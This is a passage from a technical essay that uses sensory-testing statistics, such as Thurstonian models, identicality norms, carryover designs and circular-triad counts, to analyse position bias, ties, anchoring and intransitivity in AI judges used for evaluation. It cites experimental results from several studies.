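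In *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015) fit the model to test pairs and identical pairs together. The identical pairs help show how readily people state a preference, and the test pairs show how far apart the products are.

### The identicality norm

In 2012 Daniel and John Ennis proposed the term identicality norm for the share of people expected to state a preference between identical samples in a product category. A company that knows the norm can learn more from a tied result. Suppose that when people compare identical chips, 35 percent prefer each sample and 30 percent have no preference, but when they compare two new recipes, 45 percent prefer each and 10 percent have no preference. The recipes tie, but fewer people are indifferent than with identical chips, which suggests that the recipes appeal to different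 groups. A forced choice would have shown only an even split.

The norm is itself an estimate. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) shows that the test originally proposed for it produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. As a rough illustration, suppose a company estimates the norm from 100 people and tests a new pair on 100 others. Both sets of answers contain sampling error, but a test that treats the norm as exact ignores the error in the first set. The usual chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, then averages twice what it should. If the new pair is also identical, the test will declare a difference about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Estimating the norm from 1,000 people would reduce this to about 7 percent. Christensen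 and colleagues compared five tests and found two that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

A norm from the wrong population also misleads. Only 9 percent of Japanese tasters chose "no preference" between two identical juices, so they would seem to have strong, divided tastes if a company compared them with the American norm of 24 percent. A developer would therefore need a separate norm for each AI judge and each prompt, and probably for each kind of response.

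### Exact copies and reworded answers

The obvious way to test an AI judge for false preferences is to put the same response in both slots. Usami and colleagues did this with 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with responses labelled as better or worse. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, each with two prompts that allowed a tie. The neutral prompt asked for a tie if the responses were substantially equivalent. The strict prompt allowed a winner only if one response had a material advantage. None of the four combinations of judge and prompt produced a false preference in 102 pairs, so each combination's true rate is below about 2.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. They also tested two other judges on the same tasks. One made no errors, and gpt-oss-120b made two in 102 with the neutral prompt and none with the strict one.

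This looks far better than the tasters' record, but the same researchers also tried pairs that were equal without being identical. They set ten tasks with five requirements each and built 60 pairs in which both responses met the same requirements in different words. Their lengths differed by at most five words. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, again with ties allowed. The first column of results counts false preferences on exact copies, and the others show how the 60 reworded pairs divide:

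| Judge | Exact copies | Same response wins twice | Same slot wins twice | Winner once, tie once | Tie twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama-3.1-8B never preferred one of two copies, yet it named a winner in every verdict on the reworded pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 99 percent of verdicts and Qwen2.5-32B in 26 percent. (A pair with one winner and one tie counts as half, because only one of its two verdicts names a winner.)

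The overall rates combine different problems. Almost all of Llama's preferences were for a slot, which swapping would expose. Nearly half of Qwen2.5-14B's were stable, meaning the same response won in both orders. Swapping can't remove those, because the judge was reacting to something in the text, whether a turn of phrase or a real difference that the list of requirements missed. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's were one-sided, with a winner in one order and a tie in the other, as one would expect from a judge that is close to its threshold and gets pushed over it by the order or by noise.

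Identical pairs are an easier test for a language model than for a taster. Two sips of the same juice can taste different, and the taster can't check directly whether the samples match. A language model has both texts in its context, so it can detect that they match word for word and answer "tie" without assessing their quality. Even a judge that doesn't look for repetition would have little reason, apart from position, to assess the same words differently.

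Even so, testing exact copies takes little effort and can reveal faults in the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner all 80 times when both responses were empty or contained only spaces, so developers whose pipelines sometimes produce blank responses would need to remove them before judging.

### What a stricter prompt changes

The strict prompt ended Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences on the reworded pairs. It also cut the judge's success rate from 0.940 to 0.500 on pairs that differed by one requirement, and the lost correct verdicts became ties. Under the threshold model, this could happen because the judge became more cautious or because it became less able to see the difference, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

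With the ordinary prompt, the results correspond to a τ of 1.60 and a d' of 3.80 for the pairs that differ by one requirement. If the strict prompt raised τ to 3.80 and left d' unchanged, the success rate would be 50 percent and 0.7 percent of verdicts would be false preferences. A small experiment would probably find none. If the strict prompt instead raised τ to 3.2 and lowered d' to 3.2, the success rate would still be 50 percent, but 2.4 percent of verdicts would be false preferences. A small experiment could miss these too.

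The RewardBench 2 tasks are more informative, because the judges sometimes picked the wrong response there. The table shows the counts that Usami and colleagues report for pairs with a labelled better response, together with the τ and d' that they imply:

| Judge and prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong | τ | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
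| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.19 | 1.35 |

The strict prompt seems mainly to have raised the threshold for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3.6-35B, wrong choices and ties both increased. A higher threshold can turn wrong choices into ties but can't add wrong choices, so the increase hints at some loss of sensitivity. But the standard error of each d' is about 0.15, so both falls in d' could be due to chance. The fit also assumes a single d' for pairs of very different difficulty. Usami and colleagues don't infer a change in threshold or sensitivity from these counts.

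With its fitted threshold (τ) of 0.01, Qwen2.5-32B should tie on less than 1 percent of identical pairs, but it tied on all 102. Either the judge recognised the copies, or most of what the fitted model treats as noise is the judge's reaction to differences between texts, which copies don't have. In both cases, a developer can't use exact copies to set the threshold for ordinary pairs, although Bi and colleagues do this with identical food samples.

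### Finding pairs that are equal but not identical

A better counterpart to the identical food sample would be two different responses of equal quality, but it is hard to show that they are equal. Usami and colleagues collected verdicts on 51 pairs of natural-language answers that the benchmark treats as equally good, then excluded them because nobody had independently checked that the answers were equally good.

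A developer can check directly whether two programs do the same thing. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, almost 52,000 in all, to confirm which ones agreed. Three judges compared the programs in both orders, with a neutral and a strict prompt, and declared a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs every time. Qwen3.8 also chose the correct program over the faulty one in 95 to 96 percent of verdicts, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time.

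So AI judges can recognise that different texts are equal, at least when the programs are simple and the prompt tells them to ignore style, length and efficiency. But this ability can be fragile. In a follow-up with 32 of the tasks, the researchers also showed a third program that the judges could not choose. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.8 then called 86 percent of equivalent pairs ties, down from 100 percent.

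For ordinary prose, a tester can keep the content fixed and change the presentation. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took answers to factual questions and added a block of citations that repeated evidence already in the answer. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86 percent of verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47 percent. Claude and DeepSeek had returned a tie for every pair of exact copies. When they added empty text instead, the longer answer lost in over 90 percent of each judge's verdicts.

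These pairs give the reader the same information, but a reader might reasonably prefer an answer with sources, or one without padding. Zhao and colleagues also asked two people to check 200 more natural pairs, which had the same final answer but presented their evidence differently. Both people called 183 of the pairs equivalent. They were asked mainly about correctness, though, so their agreement doesn't show that people would like the two answers equally. To validate pairs for a preference test, a developer would have to ask people which answer they prefer, and the evidence from chips suggests that many would name a favourite anyway. A more realistic standard would be for a large panel, shown the pair in balanced orders, to split evenly and to answer "no preference" about as often as it does on exact copies.

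A test set also needs pairs with a real but modest difference. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. In 91 of them, both annotators preferred the complete answer. The table shows how often each judge did so as the prompt became stricter about ignoring presentation:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Correctness first | Tie if both are correct |
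|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 43% | 52% |

The last column mostly shows judges obeying the prompt, which told them to ignore missing support. The middle column is more worrying because its prompt explicitly allowed the judge to use more complete support to break a tie. Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties, and these ties had little to do with human uncertainty. At least one annotator had recorded a tie on 12 percent of the pairs that Claude called ties, compared with 9 percent of all pairs.

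Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the task into two steps. The judge first reduces both answers to a fixed list of facts, reasoning steps and missing support, with the citations removed, and then compares the lists. With this method, all five judges they tried preferred the complete answer in at least 96.5 percent of verdicts, though it cost five to six times as much for GPT-5.5. Because the first step already records what is missing, much of the judging may happen there.

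Ties can also hide differences when a judge scores each response separately. In Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67 percent of pairs tied. GPT-5 then directly compared the responses in 3,662 pairs that were tied on its scores but not under the reference standard. It named a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. A coarse scoring scale, like the 6-point scale in the taste tests, reduces false preferences partly by making all preferences harder to express.

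### Why a flipped verdict is not a tie

Many developers show each pair in both orders and record a tie when the judge picks different winners. But a judge that picks the first slot twice has named a winner both times, whereas an answer of "tie" means it found the responses too close to separate. The change in winner shows only that order or noise outweighed any difference the judge detected. That difference may be small, or the judge's preference for the slot may be large.

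Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, examined ties in decisions by Qwen3.6-27B. Each decision combined four verdicts, from two wordings of the prompt, each with the responses in both orders. The verdicts split two to two in 19 percent of decisions at a temperature of 1 and in 39 percent at a temperature of 0. In 905 of the 929 splits across five sets of decisions at temperature 0, the judge chose whichever response was shown first all four times, so hardly any of these splits came from the judge wavering between equally good responses.

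Feng and colleagues also prove that a judge can favour the right response on average and still produce mostly splits. For example, one judge might pick the right response 60 percent of the time in either order. Over four verdicts, two in each order, it will split two to two 35 percent of the time. A second judge might always pick the right response when it comes first, but only 20 percent of the time when it comes second. Its average is also 60 percent, but it will split 64 percent of the time. If the developer counts every split as a tie, the right response wins 48 percent of decisions with the first judge and 36 percent with the second. If the developer breaks splits with a coin toss, the right response wins 65 percent with the first judge and 68 percent with the second.

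How splits are treated can therefore change what an experiment appears to show. When Feng and colleagues counted splits as abstentions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points as its temperature was lowered from 1 to 0. When they settled the splits in the same verdicts by coin toss, accuracy rose by 8.0 points. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 18.0.

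*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a protocol that separates the two outcomes by letting the judge answer "no preference" and picking a winner at random if its verdicts in the two orders disagree. The random choice avoids treating a flip as equality, but it also discards any leaning in the judge's verdicts. A developer who stores both original verdicts can recover some of that leaning later by fitting an order term or asking the judge again.

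## Carryover, contrast and fatigue across a series of judgments

When a taster judges a series of samples in an hour, or a developer puts twenty pairs into one prompt, an earlier item or verdict can influence a later one. This influence is called carryover, and balancing which item comes first within each pair doesn't remove it.

### What changes as a taster goes on

The 1992 edition of ISO's vocabulary for sensory analysis defines sensory adaptation as a temporary change in the sensitivity of a sense organ after continued or repeated stimulation. Sensory fatigue is adaptation in which sensitivity falls, as when lemonade tastes less sweet after a slice of cake. Contrast increases people's response to the difference between two samples, and convergence reduces it. For example, contrast would make a mediocre juice score lower after an excellent one than it would alone, and convergence would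 make it score higher.

Boredom affects liking more than perception. The closest technical concept is sensory-specific satiety, in which people like a flavour less as they eat more of it, though they may still taste it as clearly as before.

In Thurstone's model, contrast widens the gap between two impressions, while convergence and sensory fatigue narrow it. Satiety lowers the impressions of later samples, and a taster's wandering attention increases the noise, σ.

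Carryover, contrast and fatigue can occur in the same session. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), Korean women rated a vegan ramen on a 9-point scale. It scored 7.2 when they tasted it alone and 6.4 when they also tasted two or four others. In laboratory sessions with several ramens, it scored 7.3 when it came first and 5.4 when it came fifth. People who ate one ramen a day at home showed no significant order effect. However, the home group also cooked a full portion themselves, and only about nine people can have tasted this ramen fifth in the laboratory.

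An almond drink in the same study scored highest in the laboratory when it was served last. People liked it clearly more than its rivals, so contrast with them may have raised its score. The ramen was much closer to its rivals in liking and has a stronger flavour, so satiety may have mattered more. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of contrast and satiety.

### Rinsing, pausing and warming up

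In the laboratory, Yoon and colleagues gave people water and unsalted crackers between ramens and allowed ten minutes for each. They note that testers usually limit a session to five or six samples, although one earlier study found no harm from twelve.

Rinses and pauses don't remove all carryover. In *Sequence effects in hedonic judgments of taste stimuli*, Schifferstein and Kuiper (1997) had people rate the pleasantness of 50 small cups of flavoured water in an hour, rinsing after every cup. A new cup came every 50 or 60 seconds. One experiment used five different taste solutions, and the other used five strengths of sugar water.

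Ratings took 3 cups to settle in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and the researchers excluded these early ratings from the main analysis. A tester can likewise serve warm-up samples and ignore their ratings, though 12 would use up much of a session.

In the remaining ratings, a pleasant cup lowered the rating of the next one, which is contrast. But when people had rated a cup higher than they usually rated it, they tended to rate the next one high too. In standardised units, the contrast effect was −0.05 in one experiment and −0.15 in the other, and the second effect was +0.10 and +0.07, though the +0.07 was not significant in a more robust analysis. A good mood lasting two minutes could also produce the second effect, so it doesn't prove that the earlier answer influenced the later one.

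The raw data for sugar water also contained a false sequence effect. A high rating seemed to predict another high rating even six cups later, mostly because some people gave higher ratings throughout. A developer who pooled ratings from lenient and strict AI judges could see the same false effect.

In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018) measured carryover in liking scores. They had 540 people rate a good, a medium and a poor grape juice on a 9-point scale, with 90 people in each of the six possible orders. Their second model estimated how much each juice raised or lowered the score of the next one. The estimates ran from −0.15 to +0.10 for colour and from −0.10 to +0.07 for taste, and none was significant. By comparison, the juices' scores differed by almost 4 points.

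In the third model, carryover is proportional to how much people like a juice. This model gave a significant contrast effect for colour, equal to 15 percent of the effect of the juice itself. The result is doubtful because it implies that the best-liked colour lowers the next score by 0.23 and the least-liked raises it by 0.37, whereas the second model's estimates were +0.10 and +0.05, each with a standard error of 0.08. The carryover was therefore small at most, and its estimated direction differs between the models. People could also see all three juices at once and taste them again, which may have weakened the carryover.

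Comparing each sample with a fixed reference may also reduce order effects. In *Complementary evaluation approaches for sensory acceptance* (2025), 180 consumers evaluated six varieties of cucumber. The order of presentation affected their scores when they rated each variety by itself, but not when they compared each one with a reference sample.

### Three models of a tasting sequence

Carryover can also affect how well people tell samples apart. Using salt solution and water, O'Mahony and Odbert (1985) confirmed in *A Comparison of Sensory Difference Testing Procedures* that people do better in a triangle test with one strong and two weak samples than with two strong and one weak, although the products are the same. Thurstone's basic model predicts no such difference, but O'Mahony and Odbert's sequential sensitivity analysis explains it by the order of tasting, because how easily people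 can tell salt from water depends on what their mouths have adapted to.

Ennis and O'Mahony (1995), in *Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice*, built a similar idea into a Thurstone model. They call each cup a conditional stimulus because its taste depends partly on the state of the mouth. Water after salt and water after water therefore have separate distributions of impressions. Two products, each tasted after either one, have four distributions instead of Thurstone's two.

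Neither model could explain results with apple juice, which has a stronger flavour than dilute salt water. In *Effects of order of tasting in sensory difference tests using apple juice* (2009), tasters took three-sample directional tests on two easily confused versions of a juice, with various rinsing routines between cups. The researchers then developed a third model, sequential perception analysis, which keeps the Thurstone approach but lets adaptation build up gradually from cup to cup. It also includes cognitive contrast, in which a cup seems different because the taster mentally compares it with an earlier one. This model even explained differences between individual orders of the three cups, which the two earlier models had not.

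The researchers developed the model to explain these same results, so a test on another strongly flavoured drink would be better evidence. *The evolution of a model* (2007) had already outlined a version with eight distributions to include cognitive contrast, and *A predictive model for sensory difference tests accounting for sequence effects* (2008) used sixteen. The predictions improved, but each larger version requires a tester to estimate more quantities. All of these models cover only how people tell samples apart, so how carryover affects which sample people like remains an open question.

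### A Williams design for four items

A tester who can't prevent carryover can at least spread it evenly. Williams designs, published in 1949, do this for the item immediately before. Here is one for four items:

| Sequence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item appears once in each position and directly follows every other item once. The first row is ABDC, and each later row moves every letter of the previous row one step along the alphabet, with D going back to A. The steps within the first row are all different (one letter from A to B, two from B to D, and three from D to C, through A and B), so every ordered pair of neighbours occurs exactly once. A single square can achieve this balance for any even number of items, but Torrico and colleagues needed all six orders to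 achieve it with three juices.

The design doesn't balance influence from two items back. A comes two places after B in the second sequence and two places after D in the third, but never two places after C. If C leaves a long aftertaste, it can affect B and D from two places back, but not A.

Even carryover from only the previous item can distort simple averages. Suppose A is so good that it lowers the next item's score by 1 point. B, C and D each follow A in one of the four sequences, so each loses a quarter of a point on average. A never follows itself and loses nothing, so its lead is a quarter of a point too large. The tester can remove this error only by estimating the carryover and subtracting it, as the second grape-juice model does.

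### Earlier verdicts in an AI judge's context

Earlier items and verdicts in a batch can influence a language model's later judgments, even though the model doesn't tire or get full. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied this by giving three judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Each judge accepted or rejected the proposals in turn.

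Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that immediately followed an acceptance. Some of this gap would appear without any carryover. Each proposal occurs only once in a batch, so after a good one the rest are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this could explain up to 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap.

To separate carryover from quality, Li and Ding fitted a model with a quality value for every proposal. In its simplest form it is

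logit P(accept) = θ + βy + γf + u

Here θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest. The judge's leniency, u, varies around zero from batch to batch.

The serial term β was negative for all three judges, meaning that accepting one proposal lowered the odds of accepting the next. It was −0.53 for Gemini, which multiplies those odds by 0.59, and −1.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which multiplies them by 0.35. Claude's verdicts also depended on those two and three places back, and GPT-5.4-mini's on the one three places back, so a Williams design would not fully balance carryover for either judge. Leniency varied most between batches for GPT-5.4-mini. In a batch one standard deviation stricter than average, its odds of accepting any proposal were about a third of those in an average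 batch.

The first-item effect γ was −0.53 for Gemini and +1.88 for Claude. When all six proposals are equally good, the one-step model predicts that Claude will accept 91 percent of those in first place, 42 percent of those in second and 51 to 54 percent of those in later places. Gemini's predicted rates stay between 66 and 70 percent. Li and Ding checked the models on 100 new batches, and 34 of 36 observed frequencies for verdicts one to three places apart fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals.

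The negative β looks like contrast, but the judge could be reacting to either the previous verdict or the quality of the previous proposal. A rejection usually means that the proposal was weak, and the model includes the verdict but not the proposal's quality. Schifferstein and Kuiper included both and found that they had opposite effects. A developer could separate the two for an AI judge by changing the recorded verdict while leaving the proposal unchanged.

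Li and Ding also simulated judges like these to compare Williams designs with random orders. The task was to find the best of six items from average acceptance rates. For the judge modelled on Claude, the Williams design raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, for example from 48.1 to 51.2 percent with 18 batches. For the judge modelled on Gemini, it made no detectable difference. The design also did little for scores from the fitted model, which already accounts for position.

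Their final advice is to shuffle the items at random and fit the model, especially when comparing two groups, where average acceptance rates can mislead even in a perfectly balanced design. Suppose both items in one group have a log-odds of −0.5, so the judge accepts each 38 percent of the time. The items in the other group have log-odds of 1 and −2, which give the same average, but the judge accepts them 73 and 12 percent of the time, or 42.5 percent on average. In a simulation of two groups with equal average quality but unequal spread, a test on acceptance rates wrongly found a difference 18 percent of the time with 30 batches and 55 percent with 150. The standard test from the fitted model stayed close to the intended 5 percent. But a developer who only cares how many items the judge accepts may reasonably count the second group as better.

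All of these experiments used yes-or-no verdicts on single items. The same equation could describe a batch of pairs if "the first slot wins" replaced "accept", but Li and Ding didn't test pairs.

### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) controlled the earlier verdicts directly. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item ten times alone and ten times after each of several prepared histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions, with answers that were 90 percent "yes", 90 percent "no" or evenly mixed.

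The majority answer with a history differed from the majority answer without one in 15.3 percent of cases. Some of these differences must be noise, because two sets of ten answers to a close question can have different majorities. The average shift was about three times as large for items on which the model had been most uncertain as for items on which it had always given the same answer.

Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but the study's formula gives a move towards "yes". By that formula, every kind of history made the judges more lenient. "No" became 11 points less common after mostly "no" answers and 10 points less common after a mixed history, while "yes" became 5 points more common after mostly "yes" answers. Word probabilities from two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, also moved towards "yes" after both one-sided histories. The increase in leniency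 was larger after mostly "no" answers than after mostly "yes" answers, which is the direction of contrast that Li and Ding found.

Most of the shift seems to come from having any earlier judgments in the context. A mixed history of 50 code reviews shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers by 30 points and Llama's by 45, while 50 general-knowledge questions and answers shifted them by only 5 and 18. Fifty earlier judgments had about the same effect as five.

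Temkit also placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end or spread throughout a mixed history of 50, and found no difference. This is weak evidence that position doesn't matter, because the five turns had no clear effect wherever they were placed. The shifts were between 36 and 39 points, about the same as the mixed histories produced without them.

In another experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. The items ran from clearly good through ambiguous to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 when the clearly bad items began. A judge unaffected by the history would show much the same rise, because the items themselves got worse. Temkit acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of item quality.

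A fairer test compares these answers with answers to the same items in fresh contexts. Sorting the items shifted the answers by an average of 0.015, which was not significant, while alternating good and bad items shifted them by 0.116. Opposite shifts could have cancelled out in the sorted order, but the result gives little support to the study's advice to alternate good and bad items when batching is unavoidable.

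### A score from an earlier round

Carryover can also come from an earlier verdict on the same item. Some developers have a judge score a response, send the response back for revision, and then include the old score when they ask the judge to score the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight judges and 20 texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, either by itself or with a note that called it a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, and the text never changed.

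Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. This shift towards the earlier verdict is called convergence.

The exact value of the old score may matter less than its presence. For one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 without the note and a 4 with it, whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note may have lowered the score simply because it signaled that the text had already failed once. The experiment can't isolate the cause because it never tested a high previous score and the note contained other information besides the number.

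The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages that people had labelled as compliant or not. Among 222 messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent when it saw only the message and 11.3 percent when it also saw the wrong label. Among messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label on 167 when it saw only the message. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of those when the researchers showed it that label.

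A warning to disregard the earlier verdict removed its effect on one task but not on another. On the correctly classified messages, the wrong label reduced accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and did not reduce it with the warning. On a summary scored from 0 to 5, the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

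When a judge compares each pair in both orders, including the first verdict in the second request may lead the judge to repeat it, which would make the pair look more consistent than it is.

### A fresh context or a balanced batch

Starting a fresh context for each pair does for an AI judge what a complete rinse would do for a human taster. It works better than water and crackers because it removes all carryover through the context, including influence from two or three items back, and it doesn't require modeling the sequence of judgments. It doesn't remove order effects within a pair.

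Judging each pair in a fresh call uses more tokens (the word fragments that developers pay for) than judging them in one batch, because the judge has to read the instructions again each time. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each pair takes another 1,000. Twenty fresh calls then use 40,000 input tokens, compared with 21,000 for one batch. A conversation that adds one pair per turn can be the most expensive option because each turn includes all the earlier pairs again. Twenty turns use 230,000 input tokens, though many providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

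A judge that sees each pair in a fresh context loses one possible benefit of a series. Yoon and colleagues note that tasters can become more sensitive as they gain experience and a frame of reference. A developer could try to provide this by putting the same few worked examples in every prompt. The examples might still make the judge stricter or more lenient, but they would be the same for every pair.

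If a developer has to batch judgments, a random order prevents carryover from consistently favouring one kind of response, though single labels can still be wrong. Some judges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, treat the first item differently. Starting with a warm-up pair and discarding its verdict should help with these judges, although the studies here didn't test warm-up pairs on AI judges.

A Williams design helps only if the developer wants many verdicts on each pair. For twenty pairs, it requires twenty batches, which use 420,000 tokens in the example above. Getting the same number of verdicts from fresh calls would use 800,000. But a developer who needs only one verdict on each pair in each order can use fresh calls, which would take 80,000 tokens and leave no carryover to balance.

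## Intransitive verdicts and whether a single scale fits

An AI judge's verdicts may contradict one another even when it evaluates every pair in a fresh context. For example, it might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three verdicts, yet reward models and leaderboards give every item a single score. Averaging over many verdicts will mostly remove such contradictions if they are only noise, but not if the judge's underlying preferences are circular, because then no single ranking matches them.

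### Counting circular triads

Three items form a circular triad if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to measure a judge's consistency. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI judges.

The judge compares every pair of n items once and names a winner each time. In a transitive triple, one item beats both of the others, and in a circular triad none does. An item with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so it heads that many transitive triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the number of circular triads, T:

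T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Suppose A beats B, C and D; B beats C, D and E; C beats D and E; D beats E; and E beats A. The win counts are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. There are ten triples, of which 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 are transitive, so three are circular. The most there can be is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number, which gives 5 for five items. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), is

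ζ = 1 − T/T_max = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

A ζ of 1 means that there are no circular triads, and 0 means that there are as many as possible. Two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are circular, so tossing a coin for every pair among five items produces 2.5 circular triads on average, for a ζ of 0.5. With 30 items, the average ζ from coin tosses is 0.09. A developer comparing coefficients from different numbers of items therefore has to allow for this difference in the chance average.

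The judge in the example scores worse than a coin, but only one verdict is out of place. If A had beaten E, the order would be a perfect A, B, C, D, E. If the misplaced verdict had instead been C beating A, there would have been one circular triad and a ζ of 0.8. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme case with 102 items, in which reversing one verdict creates either 1 circular triad or 100, depending on which verdict it is. The number of circular triads depends on how far apart the misjudged items are in the order, as well as on how many verdicts are wrong.

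### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

If a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair, transitivity has to be defined in terms of win rates. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates.

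Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V satisfy both the weak and the strong condition, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Real judges may satisfy only the weak one. If A beats B 88 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C only 73 percent of the time, the order is clear but no single scale fits the rates. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence that people violate the weak condition and plenty that they violate the strong one.

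The strong condition is equivalent to requiring that if X does better than Y against one opponent, X does better than Y against every opponent. A leaderboard that ranks models by their win rates against a single baseline relies on this. Without it, changing the baseline can change the ranking even if there are no cycles.

### How often noise produces a cycle

Suppose three items lie one unit of log-odds apart on a Bradley-Terry scale, with A at the top and C at the bottom. A beats B 73.1 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 88.1 percent of the time. The judge compares each pair once, with independent noise. The chances of the two possible cycles are

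A beats B, B beats C, C beats A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064

B beats A, C beats B, A beats C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

A cycle therefore occurs 12.7 percent of the time, although the items lie on a perfect scale. The first direction needs one large upset and the second needs two smaller ones, but they are equally likely. In terms of the items' strengths, the first has probability

π_A/(π_A + π_B) × π_B/(π_B + π_C) × π_C/(π_C + π_A)

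The second product has the same three denominators, and its numerators are π_B, π_C and π_A, so the two products are equal whatever the strengths are. Equivalently, the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A always multiply to 1.

If a developer repeats the three comparisons many times and one direction of the cycle keeps occurring more often than the other, that is evidence against a single Bradley-Terry scale. A slight excess is weaker evidence against a single scale, because Thurstone's model also uses one and gives the two directions slightly different probabilities. For items spaced one unit of d' apart, these are 4.5 and 5.3 percent.

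An order effect can also create a large excess of cycles. If A always comes first against B, B against C, and C against A, an order term b makes one direction of the cycle exp(3b) times as common as the other. With b = 0.896, as in the earlier worked case, the ratio is about 15. Balancing the orders removes nearly all of the excess.

Repetition also separates noise from real cycles. If the developer takes the majority of nine independent verdicts on each pair, the chance of a cycle in the example falls from 12.7 to 0.6 percent, while a real cycle would appear more reliably. At temperature zero, however, an AI judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, so a chance reaction to the wording would look like a lasting preference. The developer would have to vary the wording of the prompt as well.

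Maydeu-Olivares notes in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that Thurstone's model rules out cycles if a judge forms one impression of each item and uses it in every comparison. In 1987 Yoshio Takane therefore added a separate error for each pair. Maydeu-Olivares fitted Takane's version to data from 580 police trainees, who chose which of two adjectives described them better. The model fitted well only when the size of the error could differ between pairs.

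Verdicts can be intransitive without forming a cycle, as when a judge calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and then prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats this pattern as irrational, but a judge with a threshold for stating a preference would produce it. If A lies 0.6 above B, B lies 0.6 above C and the threshold is 1, only the difference between A and C is large enough to produce a winner.

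### Tversky's gambles and job applicants

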